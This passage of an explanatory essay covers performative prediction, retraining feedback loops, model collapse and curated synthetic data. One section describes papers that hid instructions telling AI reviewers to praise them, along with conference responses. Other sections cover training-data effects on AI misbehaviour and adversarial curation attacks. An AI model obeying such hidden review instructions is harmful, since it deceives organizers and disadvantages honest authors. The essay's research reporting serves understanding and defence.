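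The two rates aren't directly comparable. Some of NewsGuard's questions assumed the false claim was true, and others were written as if by someone who wanted to spread it. Such questions should produce more false answers. Neither test shows that the network changed what any model learned in training. A chatbot that links to a Pravda article has probably found it by searching. To test whether the articles affected training, researchers would need to turn off search or, better, train similar models with and without the articles.

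Who can fix the problem depends on how the articles affect chatbots. If chatbots find them through search, the companies can stop retrieving from those sites, and news organizations can help by covering the neglected subjects. If the models were changed by training on them, only the companies can remove them from the training data, and they might have to retrain the models. In either case, the network's operators are to blame for publishing false claims, whether or not they had chatbots in mind.

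Some writers, including the economist Tyler Cowen and the essayist Gwern Branwen, say openly that they write partly for AI models, hoping to influence what future models know or value. This is hard to object to when the writing is honest and signed. Authors have always written for readers they would never meet, and a company that doesn't want these essays can leave them out of its training data.

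Some evidence suggests that what people write about AI affects how models behave. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained language models from scratch with different amounts of text about AI systems behaving well or badly. Models trained on more text about badly behaved AI chose harmful actions more often in tests. Adding text about well-behaved AI reduced the rate of such choices from 45 to 9 percent. Later training to turn the models into assistants weakened these effects but didn't remove them.

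The experiment is not a good reason for novelists and safety researchers to stop describing dangerous AI. It added a large amount of artificial text, so it shows what a designer can do by changing the mix of training text, not what one writer can do by publishing a story. The models were also much smaller than leading commercial ones. A writer can't know which companies will use a text or what they will combine it with, but a designer can measure the text's effect and add other material to balance it. Warnings about AI are also useful to the people who read them.

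### Papers with instructions for AI reviewers

Researchers have a more direct way to influence chatbots that read their papers. Conferences ask researchers to review each other's submissions, and some reviewers have a chatbot do it. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported finding hidden instructions in 17 papers posted online by researchers at 14 institutions in eight countries. The instructions were to give a positive review or not to mention any weaknesses. An ordinary reader couldn't see them, but a chatbot that processed the file could read them.

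A Waseda University professor who co-wrote one of the papers defended the practice as a check on lazy reviewers who use AI. But an author could catch such reviewers by making their reviews recognizable, without asking for praise. The praise benefits the author if the reviewer is never caught.

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's largest, called such instructions misconduct, even though its rules that year already barred reviewers from using AI to write reviews. It compared them to a bribe, which is wrong to offer even if the reviewer isn't allowed to accept it. Another large conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations, told authors it would treat a hidden request for a good review as a form of collusion if a reviewer's chatbot complied. It held the author responsible for the instruction and the reviewer for the content of the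 review.

In 2026, ICML used hidden instructions itself. It let some reviewers use AI under certain conditions and assigned others to a policy that banned it. The organizers then hid instructions in the submitted papers for chatbots to include particular phrases in their reviews. They rejected 497 papers submitted by reviewers who had agreed not to use AI but whose reviews contained those phrases.

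The reviewers had little reason to complain, because they had accepted the rule and broken it. Their co-authors had more reason, because they lost their papers over how a colleague had reviewed someone else's work, and many of them had probably never seen the reviews.

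## Does retraining on reshaped data settle down, and is the result good?

The cycle of adaptation and retraining could go on forever, much as publishers can keep rewriting their pages for generative search. It could also end with a model that retraining no longer changes, though that model might still be bad for its users.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard way of studying this process. A model's parameters, written together as *θ*, are the numbers that training adjusts. The distribution map D gives the distribution of the data people produce when a company deploys *θ*, written D(*θ*). A loss function measures how wrong a model is about a single case, and Risk(*θ*, D(*φ*)) is the average loss of model *θ* on the data people produce while model *φ* is in use.

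Most machine learning treats the data as fixed. If people respond to a model, the loss that matters after launch is its performative risk, Risk(*θ*, D(*θ*)), the average loss on the data that its own deployment produces. A model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower average loss on that same data. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, with each model evaluated on the data that it would itself produce.

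A designer can check for stability by fitting a new model to the current data and seeing whether it does any better. Optimality is much harder to check, because the current data don't show how people would behave under a different model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber, since nothing in the data contradicts the model.

The distribution map simplifies by assuming that the same model always leads to the same data. But listeners to a music service respond to years of earlier recommendations as well as to this week's.

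### When retraining converges

Suppose a platform uses a single number, *θ*, to predict how many minutes people will spend on a certain kind of video. The platform places these videos more prominently when the prediction is higher, so people watch them for longer. The average watch time is 1 + *εθ* minutes, where *ε* is the extra watch time that each predicted minute adds. If the loss is the squared error, the best prediction is the average, so each retraining replaces *θ* with 1 + *εθ*.

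| Number of retrainings | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction if *ε* = 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.875 |
| Prediction if *ε* = 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 2.5 | 4.75 | 8.125 |

With *ε* = 0.5, the prediction approaches 2, and its distance from 2 halves with each retraining. A prediction of 2 leads to a watch time of 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, so that model is stable. With *ε* = 1.5, each change is 1.5 times the previous one, and the predictions grow without limit. The equation has a stable solution at −2, but retraining moves away from it, and watch time can't be negative.

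The theorem that Perdomo and colleagues proved in 2020 extends this to models with many parameters. It uses three quantities:

- The sensitivity *ε* limits how far the data can move when the parameters move by one unit. The theorem measures this by the earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other if each were a pile of earth.
- The smoothness *β* limits how much the slope of the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit.
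- The strong convexity *γ* is the least rate at which that slope rises as the parameters move, so it measures how firmly the data pin down the best model.

If *εβ*/*γ* is below 1, there is exactly one stable model, and retraining converges to it from any starting point. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most *εβ*/*γ*.

To see why, suppose the deployed parameters move by one unit. The data then move by at most *ε*, which changes the slope of the loss by at most *εβ*. Since the slope rises by at least *γ* per unit, the new best model can be at most *εβ*/*γ* from the old one. If that number is below 1, each round of retraining brings any two starting models closer together, and they converge to the same model. For squared error *β* equals *γ*, so the condition is *ε* < 1, the threshold in the watch-time example.

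The theorem is reassuring only if people respond to the model weakly and smoothly. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that retraining may not converge if any of the theorem's three assumptions fails to hold. Farina and Perdomo (2026) call the assumed limits on a model's influence "patently false in practice" in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*.

### When people's response jumps

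Economists had asked long before whether a published forecast could come true even though people react to it. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that it can if the outcome changes continuously with the forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain Simon's argument with a drawing. Take a square with the forecast on the horizontal axis and the outcome on the vertical axis, both running from 0 to 1. Anyone who draws a line from the left edge to the right edge without lifting the pencil has to meet the diagonal, where the forecast equals the outcome.

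Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the line jumps over the diagonal. It could describe a school that offers extra help whenever it predicts that a group of students has at most a 1/2 chance of graduating. Suppose that everyone who gets help graduates and nobody else does. If the school predicts 0, the students get help and all graduate. Retraining on that result gives a prediction of 1, so the next group gets no help and nobody graduates. Retraining on the latest data therefore makes the predictions alternate between 0 and 1 forever, and no stable model exists.

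The school could instead fit its model to all the data so far. The prediction is then the average of all past outcomes, which gives

0, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 1/2, 4/7, …

The outcomes still alternate, but the average settles close to 1/2, which happens to be the performatively optimal prediction. Its squared error is 0.25, and every other prediction does worse on the data it produces. But 1/2 isn't stable, because at exactly that prediction everyone gets help and graduates, so the prediction that best fits the latest data is 1.

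Real responses are rarely this extreme, but cutoffs are common. Schools often decide whom to help by comparing a predicted chance of graduating with a cutoff, and doctors do the same with a predicted risk of disease. A tiny change in the prediction can then greatly change what happens to someone.

### Why a stable model can be hard to find

If the response is continuous and the parameters stay within a limited range, a many-dimensional version of the pencil argument shows that a stable model exists, but it gives no way to find one. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* proves that finding a stable model, even approximately, is PPAD-hard once *εβ*/*γ* is slightly above 1.

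PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution but that nobody knows how to solve quickly in general. A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in the class. The class includes finding a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary game, which most computer scientists doubt can be done quickly.

The watch-time example with *ε* = 1.5 took only a line of algebra because it had one parameter and no limits on its value. With many parameters that each have to stay between 0 and 1, the problem can be hard even when the loss is squared error and people respond linearly. The paper also proves that in some cases any method based on retraining needs exponentially many rounds. These are worst-case results, so they don't show that any particular company's ranker is hard to stabilize.

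A company can avoid both difficulties by using a mixture, which means keeping several models and drawing one at random for each prediction. The mixture is stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produces. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) shows that a large family of ordinary training methods leads to a stable mixture for any distribution map.

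Their proof uses regret, which is a learner's total loss so far minus the total loss of the single model that would have done best on the same data. For a no-regret learner, the average regret per round shrinks toward zero even if an opponent looks at each model before choosing the data that will test it. People who react to a model can't make the data any harder than that opponent could. So if a company runs a no-regret learner for many rounds and then draws at random from all the models it produced, no single model would have done much better on the resulting data, which is the definition of a stable mixture. Gradient descent, the usual method of training a model in small steps, is a no-regret learner under fairly mild conditions.

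If the school in the example alternates between predicting 0 and 1, its squared error is always 1. A constant prediction of 1/2 would have had an error of 0.25 on the same outcomes, so this mixture isn't stable. If the school instead fits all the data so far, its average error is 0.24 higher than that of the constant prediction after 8 rounds, but only 0.025 higher after 100.

This mixture is nearly stable and nearly optimal, yet every other group of students gets no help because the prediction is a little above 1/2. A model that always predicted 0 would be wrong every time, but every student would graduate.

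The no-regret method also needs many deployments. In their paper on minimal deployments, Farina and Perdomo point out that a large platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. Their alternative needs roughly *d* log(1/*e*) deployments, where *d* is the number of parameters and *e* is the error the company will accept. For a given model, cutting the error to a tenth adds a fixed number of deployments, whereas the no-regret method would need at least about ten times as many. But the total still grows with *d*, so the alternative suits small models and is impractical for one with millions of parameters.

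Mixtures also help when several companies shape the same data, as navigation apps do with traffic. Farina and Perdomo describe an earlier theorem by Narang and colleagues showing that retraining converges if the squares of all the companies' *εβ*/*γ* ratios add up to less than 1. Four companies with a ratio of 0.5 each already reach that limit, so the market could keep changing even though any of them would converge alone. If they all use no-regret learners, the mixture of their joint choices is stable however many companies there are.

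### When the model has more influence than the content

Hardt takes a different approach to strong influence. Suppose an outcome such as watch time is

*a* × (stable signal) + *c* × (prediction).

The stable signal is the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the deployed model. The number *c* has the same role as *ε* in the watch-time example, so if *c* is above 1, ordinary retraining makes the predictions grow without limit.

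Hardt solves this by rescaling the predictions after every retraining so that their overall size stays the same. Rescaling doesn't change the order of the items, which is all a ranker uses. Hardt proves that the rescaled predictions converge to the direction of the stable signal unless they start out exactly opposite to it. The predictions become proportional to the signal, so they rank the items in the same order.

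The theorem treats the predictions and the signal as vectors and measures the error as the tangent of half the angle between them. Each round multiplies this error by at most *c*/(*a* + *c*). If the model's influence is nine times as strong as the signal, the factor is 0.9, so the error halves within 7 rounds and falls to a tenth within 22. The predictions move toward the signal because it pushes them the same way in every round, while the model's influence only repeats the previous predictions. Hardt concludes that if clicks depend 90 percent on the display ranking and 10 percent on an item's quality, repeated retraining will eventually settle on quality. The same reasoning applies to language models that train partly on their own output.

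A designer can also limit predictions by penalizing large ones. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* warns that such a penalty may remove the stable models that were worth finding. In Hardt's model, though, the designer can recover the original stable model from the penalized predictions.

The designer can measure the model's influence on the data by comparing three consecutive versions. In the watch-time example with *ε* = 1.5, the first three predictions are 0, 1 and 2.5. They rose by 1 and then by 1.5, and the second change divided by the first is the strength of the feedback. This works only if nothing else changed in the meantime, but it gives a company that keeps its old models a way to estimate its own effect on the data, which outsiders usually lack.

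The main theorem assumes that the ranker influences every item equally. Hardt also considers influence that varies between items, which can make the final order wrong. Suppose one video has a signal of 0.8 and gains 0.2 minutes for each predicted minute, while another has a signal of 0.6 and gains 0.5. Their stable predictions are 0.8/(1 − 0.2) = 1 and 0.6/(1 − 0.5) = 1.2, so the video with the weaker signal ranks first. This could easily happen on a real platform if a prominent position helps a flashy video more than a plain one.

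### When the stable signal is bait

The theorem requires only that the stable signal not depend on the deployed model. Hardt says that the signal in the watch-time example "might" be a measure of video quality, but the appeal of a misleading headline also meets the condition. On the imaginary platform from the first section, a post with quality *q* and bait *b* draws *q* + 2*b* clicks, so bait is part of the signal.

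The first section compared an honest post, which draws 1 click and gives the reader a value of 1, with a baited post, which draws 1.5 clicks and gives the reader 0.25. Suppose the designer starts with a ranker that scores posts by their value to the reader, and the ranker's influence on clicks is nine times as strong as the posts' own appeal. The honest post starts far ahead, but each round of retraining and rescaling moves the scores closer to the posts' own appeal, and after 13 rounds the baited post ranks first. It stays there because the scores keep moving toward that appeal, which is higher for the baited post. The theorem showing that a platform can recover from a bad ranker therefore also implies that it will lose a good one if it trains on the wrong outcome.

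That example involves only selection, since neither post changed. The theorem also holds under adaptation. Hardt allows the mix of content to change almost arbitrarily, as long as every kind of item still appears sometimes. The model learns the best prediction for each kind of item separately, so making one kind more common doesn't affect what it learns about that kind. This helps in proving convergence, but the conclusion would be the same if honest posts fell from half of the platform to one in a thousand.

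After creators on the imaginary platform learn the weights and add bait, the ranker still predicts clicks exactly, so it is stable. Its loss is zero, the lowest possible, so it is also performatively optimal, even though the value to the reader has fallen to 0.

Cutting the weight on bait to 0 for everyone would bring the reader's value back to 1, but the ranker wouldn't be stable. If a few posts still contained some bait, they would get more clicks than the ranker predicted, and the next retraining would return the weight to 2. To keep the ranker better for readers, the designer would have to stop fitting it to clicks.

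### Learning and steering

A company can reduce its model's performative risk in two ways. If *φ* is the model now in use and *θ* is a possible replacement, then

Risk(*θ*, D(*θ*)) = Risk(*θ*, D(*φ*)) + [Risk(*θ*, D(*θ*)) − Risk(*θ*, D(*φ*))].

The first term on the right is the new model's loss on the current data. The term in brackets is the change in loss that comes from people responding to the new model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call reducing the first term learning and reducing the second steering. A platform learns when it discovers what people like and steers when it changes their behavior to make it easier to predict.

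Ordinary retraining fits a model to the current data without accounting for how the model will change that data. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), mention that students may study less if a model predicts that they will do badly in an exam. Ignoring such effects can lead to the worst possible model. The paper gives an example in which methods for finding a stable model converge to the one with the highest performative risk, which is the expected loss on the data that results from deploying the model.

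Suppose a school tells every student the same predicted chance of passing, *p*, and the actual chance is then 0.5 + 0.8(*p* − 0.5).

| Announced chance of passing | Share who pass | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 82% | 0.154 |
| 1 | 90% | 0.10 |

If the school first announces 0.9, 82 percent of students pass. After retraining, it announces 0.82, and about 76 percent pass. The announcements keep falling toward 0.5, which is the only stable value. The sensitivity is 0.8, so the 2020 theorem guarantees this result. Each announcement is closer to the truth than the one before, but fewer students pass each year. The squared error also rises, because an outcome with a 50 percent chance is the hardest to predict.

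A school willing to steer its students could announce 1 instead of the stable 0.5. This would double the squared error on the current data, from 0.25 to 0.5, but once students responded, the error would fall to 0.10. Announcing 0 would also bring the error down to 0.10, but only 10 percent of students would pass. Both announcements are performatively optimal, so a school that cared only about accuracy would have no reason to prefer either.

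Perdomo and colleagues describe the stable model as having "nearly minimal loss." That is reasonable when people respond weakly, because the current data then show roughly what would happen under a different model. When people respond strongly, a designer has to decide which behavior to encourage, and prediction error doesn't measure which behavior is better.

### How much a search engine can steer

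A company can steer people only if they respond to what it does. Performative power measures this response as the largest average change in people's data that any of the company's possible actions could cause. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that, under certain conditions, performative power limits how much a company can gain by steering. A company without it can only learn from people's data, much as a small farmer has to accept the market price of wheat. Competition reduces performative power, and in one simple model two companies that offer identical services have none, because users can switch.

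*Performative Power* (2022), which introduced the measure, applied it to earlier research on search advertising. Ads in the second position got about 0.023 clicks per appearance, and moving an ad to the first position added 0.0048, an increase of 21 percent.

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured the effect for ordinary search results. They built a browser extension that rearranged the results before the user saw them, choosing an arrangement at random for each search. From September 2023 to January 2024, 85 people used it, and the cleaned data contained 45,625 clicks, nearly all on Google.

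Google's top result got 43 percent of clicks in its usual place and 24 percent when the extension moved it down one place. Moving it down two places lowered its share of clicks by 27 percentage points, so Google's performative power over clicks on that result is at least 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. The effect was larger when other items competed for attention. On searches where Google showed a shopping box, ads and boxes, together with a drop of one place, reduced the top result's clicks by 66 percent.

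The researchers recruited the participants personally, so they don't represent all Google users. However, when the European Commission investigated Google for favoring its own shopping service, it had found in British data that moving a result down two places had a similar effect. The figure is a minimum because the experiment tested only modest changes, and Google could do much more than swap two results.

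Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks on average. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues conclude that all the rankings they tested, including the ones they had deliberately scrambled, were close to performatively stable. There were still signs that Google's own order was better. For example, Google's usual top result got more clicks in first place than the other results did when they were moved there. But the researchers could see this only because they had tried several orders.

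This seems to conflict with Hardt's theorem, in which retraining eventually recovers from a bad ranking. The results differ because the model influences people differently in each case. In Hardt's model, an item's advantage is proportional to its score, so two items with nearly equal scores get nearly equal help, and the signal can determine which ranks higher. In a list, the top item gets the whole advantage of first place even if its lead is tiny.

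Suppose first place on the imaginary platform is worth 2 extra clicks. If the honest post is first, it gets 3 clicks and the baited post gets 1.5. If the baited post is first, it gets 3.5 clicks and the honest post gets 1. A ranker that sorts the posts by their latest clicks will keep whichever order it started with. Researchers can correct click data for position, but they need an estimate of how much position affects clicks, and the most reliable way to get one is to vary the positions of some results.

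In this experiment, people clicked most on the first result whatever the order, so a company accused of ranking unfairly can't cite clicks on its top result as evidence that its order is fair or serves users well. High performative power shows that the company could have sent many of those clicks to other pages. It doesn't prove wrongdoing, since a search engine that puts the best page first also has a large effect on what people click. Whether the company should have sent clicks elsewhere depends on what the other pages offered and what it knew about them. It could have learned a good deal about those pages by running the same kind of experiment on its own site.

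## What happens to language models trained on text they helped to shape?

A search engine can scramble its results to find out what people would click if the ranking didn't influence them. A company training a language model has no test that easy, because it collects text from across the web, where earlier models may already have influenced the writing. A chatbot may have written a page, a person may have picked it from several chatbot drafts, or a person may have written it alone after reading thousands of chatbot answers. The company often can't tell which happened, and each affects the next model differently.

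### Model collapse and the reply to it

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when each model learns from the one before. The researchers trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on a standard collection of text, had it write a new dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that, and so on. The first model had an average perplexity of 34 on the original collection, meaning it was about as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely ones. The later models did 20 to 28 points worse. When the researchers kept a random 10 percent of the original text in each round's training data, the models got only slightly worse.

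Rare content disappears first. Suppose a model uses a certain phrase in one of every 1,000 items it writes, and the next model learns from 1,000 of those items. The chance that none of them contains the phrase is 0.999^1000, or about 37 percent. If none does, later models have nothing to learn the phrase from. Shumailov and colleagues call this loss of rare content early collapse. In late collapse, the output has little variety and barely resembles the original text.

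Few developers would throw away all their human text after one round, though. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared training only on the latest model's text with adding that text to the existing data. They trained language models with up to 125 million parameters on short children's stories. The error on the original stories kept rising when each model's stories replaced the previous data, but it stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old ones.

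They also proved a version of this for linear models, which fit a straight-line relationship to noisy data. The table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's error.

| Number of models so far | 1 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each model's data replace the old data | 1 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
| Same, but the dataset grows every round | 1 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| New data join the old data | 1 | 1.46 | 1.55 | 1.63 |

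If the data accumulate, the tenth batch makes up a tenth of the total, so its noise adds only a hundredth as much squared error as the first batch. The total squared error, relative to the first batch's, is the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The middle row shows that having more data isn't enough if all of it comes from the latest model.

Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, also conclude that training only on model output can't avoid collapse, and they estimate how much model output can safely be mixed with real data. Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, prove that the sample has to keep growing to prevent collapse in repeated training. In the linear model, an all-synthetic dataset that grew with the square of the number of rounds would keep the error below the same limit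 of 1.64, but the tenth model would need 100 times as much data as the first.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues' result is reassuring about collapse, but it doesn't show that accumulated model output is harmless. When they generated pictures of faces, the error still rose slowly as model output accumulated, and details such as glasses disappeared. The children's stories are also an odd stand-in for human writing, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote them.

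### How quickly human text corrects a model

These experiments began with good data. A company may instead start with a model whose output already differs from human writing and hope that new human text will correct it. Hardt calculates how long that correction takes, assuming that human writing itself stays stable.

Training a language model usually means minimizing cross-entropy, a loss that is lowest when the model's probability for each next word equals that word's frequency in the data. With unlimited data, the new model therefore reproduces whatever mixture it trains on. If a share *λ* of the text comes from the old model and the rest from people, then

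new model = (1 − *λ*) × human + *λ* × old model.

Subtracting the human frequency from both sides gives

new gap = *λ* × old gap.

Suppose people use the word "crucial" in 20 percent of the places where it would fit, and the model uses it in 60 percent. If *λ* is 0.9, the next model uses it in 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 60 = 56 percent, so the gap falls from 40 points to 36. After 22 rounds, the gap is about a tenth of its original size, and the model uses the word in about 24 percent of those places.

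The human share can shrink over time, but not too fast. If it goes from 1/2 to 1/3 to 1/4 and so on, the gap still falls toward zero, but if it goes from 1/4 to 1/9 to 1/16 and so on, half of the gap remains forever. Hardt's general condition is that the sum of the human shares over all rounds must grow without limit.

Correction is far slower if the company never discards old text. The current model already matches the pool of text it trained on, so adding its output leaves the pool's word frequencies unchanged. Only new human text changes them, and the same amount of it has less effect as the pool grows. Hardt shows that the gap then falls roughly as the number of rounds raised to the power −*s*, where *s* is the human share of each round's additions.

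| Human share of new text | Rounds to cut the gap to a tenth, using only the newest text | Growth in the pool to do the same, keeping everything |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 22 | 10 billion times |
| 25% | about 8 | 10,000 times |
| 50% | 3 to 4 | 100 times |

If each round adds about as much text as the pool started with, the top right entry corresponds to ten billion rounds. Even halving the gap would take about a thousand rounds.

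This result and the advice to accumulate data address different problems. Gerstgrasser and colleagues start with good data, and keeping it protects later models from accumulated noise. In Hardt's case, the pool is skewed from the start, so keeping everything preserves the skew. A company would do best to keep its old human text and discard its old models' output, which it can do only if it can tell the two apart.

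Hardt's calculation also leaves out sampling error. The formula implies that a model trained on no human text never changes, whereas Shumailov and colleagues' models lost rare content. The figure of 22 rounds is therefore more believable for a common word like "crucial" than for a phrase so rare that a new batch of human text may not contain it.

### When people choose what to publish

People rarely publish everything a model produces. The image generator Midjourney, for example, offers four pictures for each request, and users ask for a larger version of the one they like. A public dataset called JourneyDB collects those larger versions, so a model trained on it learns from users' choices as well as from Midjourney's output.

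Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, work out what this does over many rounds. They assume people choose among *K* outputs by the Bradley-Terry formula, extended to more than two options. If *K* is very large, each round multiplies an output's probability by *e*^*r*, where *r* is its reward, and then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1.

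Suppose half of a model's pictures look like paintings and half like photographs, and the reward for paintings is 1 higher. The share of paintings rises from 50 percent to 73, 88, 95 and then 98 percent over four rounds. Ferbach and colleagues show that *t* rounds of this process give the same result as RLHF with a penalty of 1/*t* for moving away from the original model, even though no one trains a reward model. The penalty that normally limits how far RLHF changes a model therefore shrinks with each round.

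The average reward rises faster when rewards vary more between outputs, and it stops rising when all outputs have the same reward. In the end, the only variety left is among outputs that tie for the highest reward. In an experiment with ten kinds of image, a preference for airplanes led the model to produce almost only images of airplanes.

In a more surprising experiment, the researchers kept the images that a classifier was most confident about, whatever they showed. The classifier recognized some kinds of image more easily than others, so the mix became more and more uneven. When real images made up two thirds of the training data, the mix stayed roughly even and the average reward still rose. Ferbach and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the model can drift from the real data, but only if curated output makes up less than 1/*K* of the training data, which is a quarter when people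 choose among four pictures.

The reward in these results reflects the preferences of the curators, who may not be typical. Ferbach and colleagues note that the creators of another image dataset, Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, warned that its raters were mostly from rich, educated, Western societies. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) studies curation for several preferences at once. It argues that variety is lost because curation aims at a single objective, and that mixing in real data is only a partial remedy. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) also allows for curators with different tastes, and relies on a fixed set of reference data to keep the process stable.

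Someone who enlarges a picture to use as wallpaper has helped to train a model, probably without knowing it. The company that trains on the picture knows, or could find out, how people selected it.

### Hostile curators and rival models

Some curators may want the model to fail. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, imagine a company that pays people to choose bad outputs on a competitor's platform. They prove that the model still comes to suit its real users if the hostile curators' preferences are positively correlated with the users', but there is no guarantee of this if the correlation is negative.

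In one simulation, users ranked ten kinds of image. When a random 20 percent of the recorded preferences were reversed, the model still produced a fair number of the users' favorites, though results varied widely between runs. Reversing a carefully chosen 20 percent made it produce mostly the kinds that users liked least.

Adding real images didn't solve this, because it pulled the model back toward the mix in the real data, which users didn't want either. Filtering out unusual choices may also remove the sincere choices of a minority. The people who deliberately choose bad outputs are clearly to blame here, but only the company they target can check its data for signs of an attack.

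Honest curation can also leave users worse off when models train on each other's output. Suppose a text model's users prefer captions that are one unit clearer but one unit less detailed. An image model learns from those captions and produces vaguer pictures. If the text model then learns from the pictures and loses two units of clarity for each missing unit of detail, its captions end up one unit less clear than they were at the start.

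Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, derive the conditions for such a reversal. Their numerical example is less convincing than it looks, because retraining would move away from the stable point at which they calculate the effect. Their experiment with two image models is better evidence. One model's curators preferred warm colors and the other's preferred cool ones. More curation made the warm model suit its users better when at most 30 percent of its synthetic images came from the cool model, but made it suit them worse in the setting where the cool model influenced it most.

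In a similar test with two small language models, one summarizing articles and the other paraphrasing short texts, each model's performance on its own task barely changed. The reversal is a real possibility, but this work doesn't show that it has happened to chatbots.

### If people come to like what they are shown

All of this assumes that people's tastes stay fixed. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026), tastes drift toward whatever the model produces. Suppose readers start with no preference between formal and casual answers, and a chatbot happens to write formally 60 percent of the time. Readers become slightly fonder of formal answers and choose more of them, so the next model writes formally more often. If the first chatbot had written formally only 40 percent of the time, readers would have come to prefer casual answers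 in the same way. In either case, readers surveyed at the end would say that the chatbot writes the way they like.

Wei and colleagues tested an image model with and without reference data, a fixed set of real examples. Without it, airplanes rose from about 10 percent of the model's images to more than 95 percent in 20 rounds when users initially preferred airplanes, and cats came to dominate when users initially preferred cats. With 90 percent reference data, the model kept producing a nearly even mix of ten kinds of image in both cases.

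But the experiment is weak evidence about drifting tastes. The simulated users wanted only airplanes, or only cats, from the start, and their tastes moved just 1 percent of the way toward the model's output in each round. Fixed preferences like those Ferbach and colleagues used would have produced much the same takeover. The proof that an early leader wins also covers only an item that already makes up more than three quarters of the output and that users already favor.

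Wei and colleagues also prove that, with enough reference data, training leads to the same result from any starting point. Their proof requires reference data to make up more than five sixths of the total, and the exact share depends on how sharply users distinguish between outputs. At the sharpness used in the experiment, only about one part in ten billion of the data could be curated output. They acknowledge that their constants are worst-case figures. The simulations suggest that far less reference data can be enough, but they do not show how much a real chatbot would need.

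### Human text that isn't independent

In Hardt's calculation, "fresh" text comes from a source that never changes. New human text may not meet that condition. Site owners rewrite pages so that chatbots will cite them, and Wei and colleagues cite research showing that writing with a language model changes the tone, vocabulary and meaning of what people write. Even if a company checked that a person wrote every word of a page, its own models could still have influenced the text.

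The effect depends on how long the model's influence on people lasts. Suppose people's underlying habits stay the same, but half of what they publish copies the current model's word frequencies. If 10 percent of the training data is human text, only 5 percent reflects people's own habits. The gap between the model's word frequencies and people's own still closes, but cutting it to a tenth takes 45 rounds of training instead of the 22 it would take without copying.

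If people's habits themselves change, the model's usage and theirs converge somewhere between where each started. In the "crucial" example, suppose that in each round people move a tenth of the way toward the model and the model moves a tenth of the way toward them.

| Round | Model, if people don't adapt | Model, if people adapt | People, if they adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 20% |
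| 1 | 56% | 56% | 24% |
| 5 | 44% | 47% | 33% |
| 10 | 34% | 42% | 38% |

The model and the people both end up using the word 40 percent of the time. The gap between them shrinks by a fifth in each round, instead of the tenth it would shrink if people never adapted. A developer who checks the model only against current human writing would see rapid progress, though half of it comes from people writing more like the model. To notice this, the developer would have to compare the model with older text as well.

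Older text contains nothing about recent events, and language was changing long before chatbots existed. A change in how people write isn't harmful just because a model caused it. The new text is better than the old if site owners make real facts easier to find, and worse if they invent statistics, even though a person wrote it. We can't tell which has happened from the share of human text in the training data.

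### Who keeps up the supply of independent text?

Shumailov and colleagues expected that data from genuine human interactions would become more valuable as model output spread across the web. That gives a company a reason to keep its old human text and pay people for new writing, because it gets the benefit itself. It has less reason to label its own output, because it can already recognize that text if it keeps records, and a label mostly helps its competitors. Each company can therefore act in its own interest while the text they all share becomes harder to use.

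Expecting writers to solve this would be unreasonable. One person who stops saying "crucial" has no noticeable effect on any model, and nobody owes a technology company a natural prose style. A contractor who is paid for human-written text and submits a chatbot's work is more responsible, because the contractor knows the buyer is paying for text written independently of a model. Someone who publishes AI-written pages without saying so falls in between, because they make the data worse for everyone but may not have promised anyone human-written text.

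AI companies are better placed to act than anyone else. They know when they released each model, and they could check whether the words it overused became more common on the web afterwards. They could keep dated copies of human text, record what their models write, and offer competitors a way to identify that output. Labels mainly help a company's competitors, but a rule that applied to every company would deal with that problem. Websites that host AI output could also keep a record that a picture or an answer came from a model and that a user picked it from several.

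Companies would still have to decide whose writing to pay for. Wei and colleagues point out that examples from underrepresented languages and specialized fields cost more to find and check. These kinds of content are also the most at risk in early collapse. In Wei and colleagues' image simulation, four of the ten kinds of image were expensive to collect, and the goal was to keep each at 8 percent of the output or more. All four missed that goal when an even mix of real images made up half of the training data. When the real images were chosen to protect those four kinds, they only had to make up a third of the training data, but they cost about 7 percent more than the even mix.

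## Can a score be designed so that adapting to it helps?

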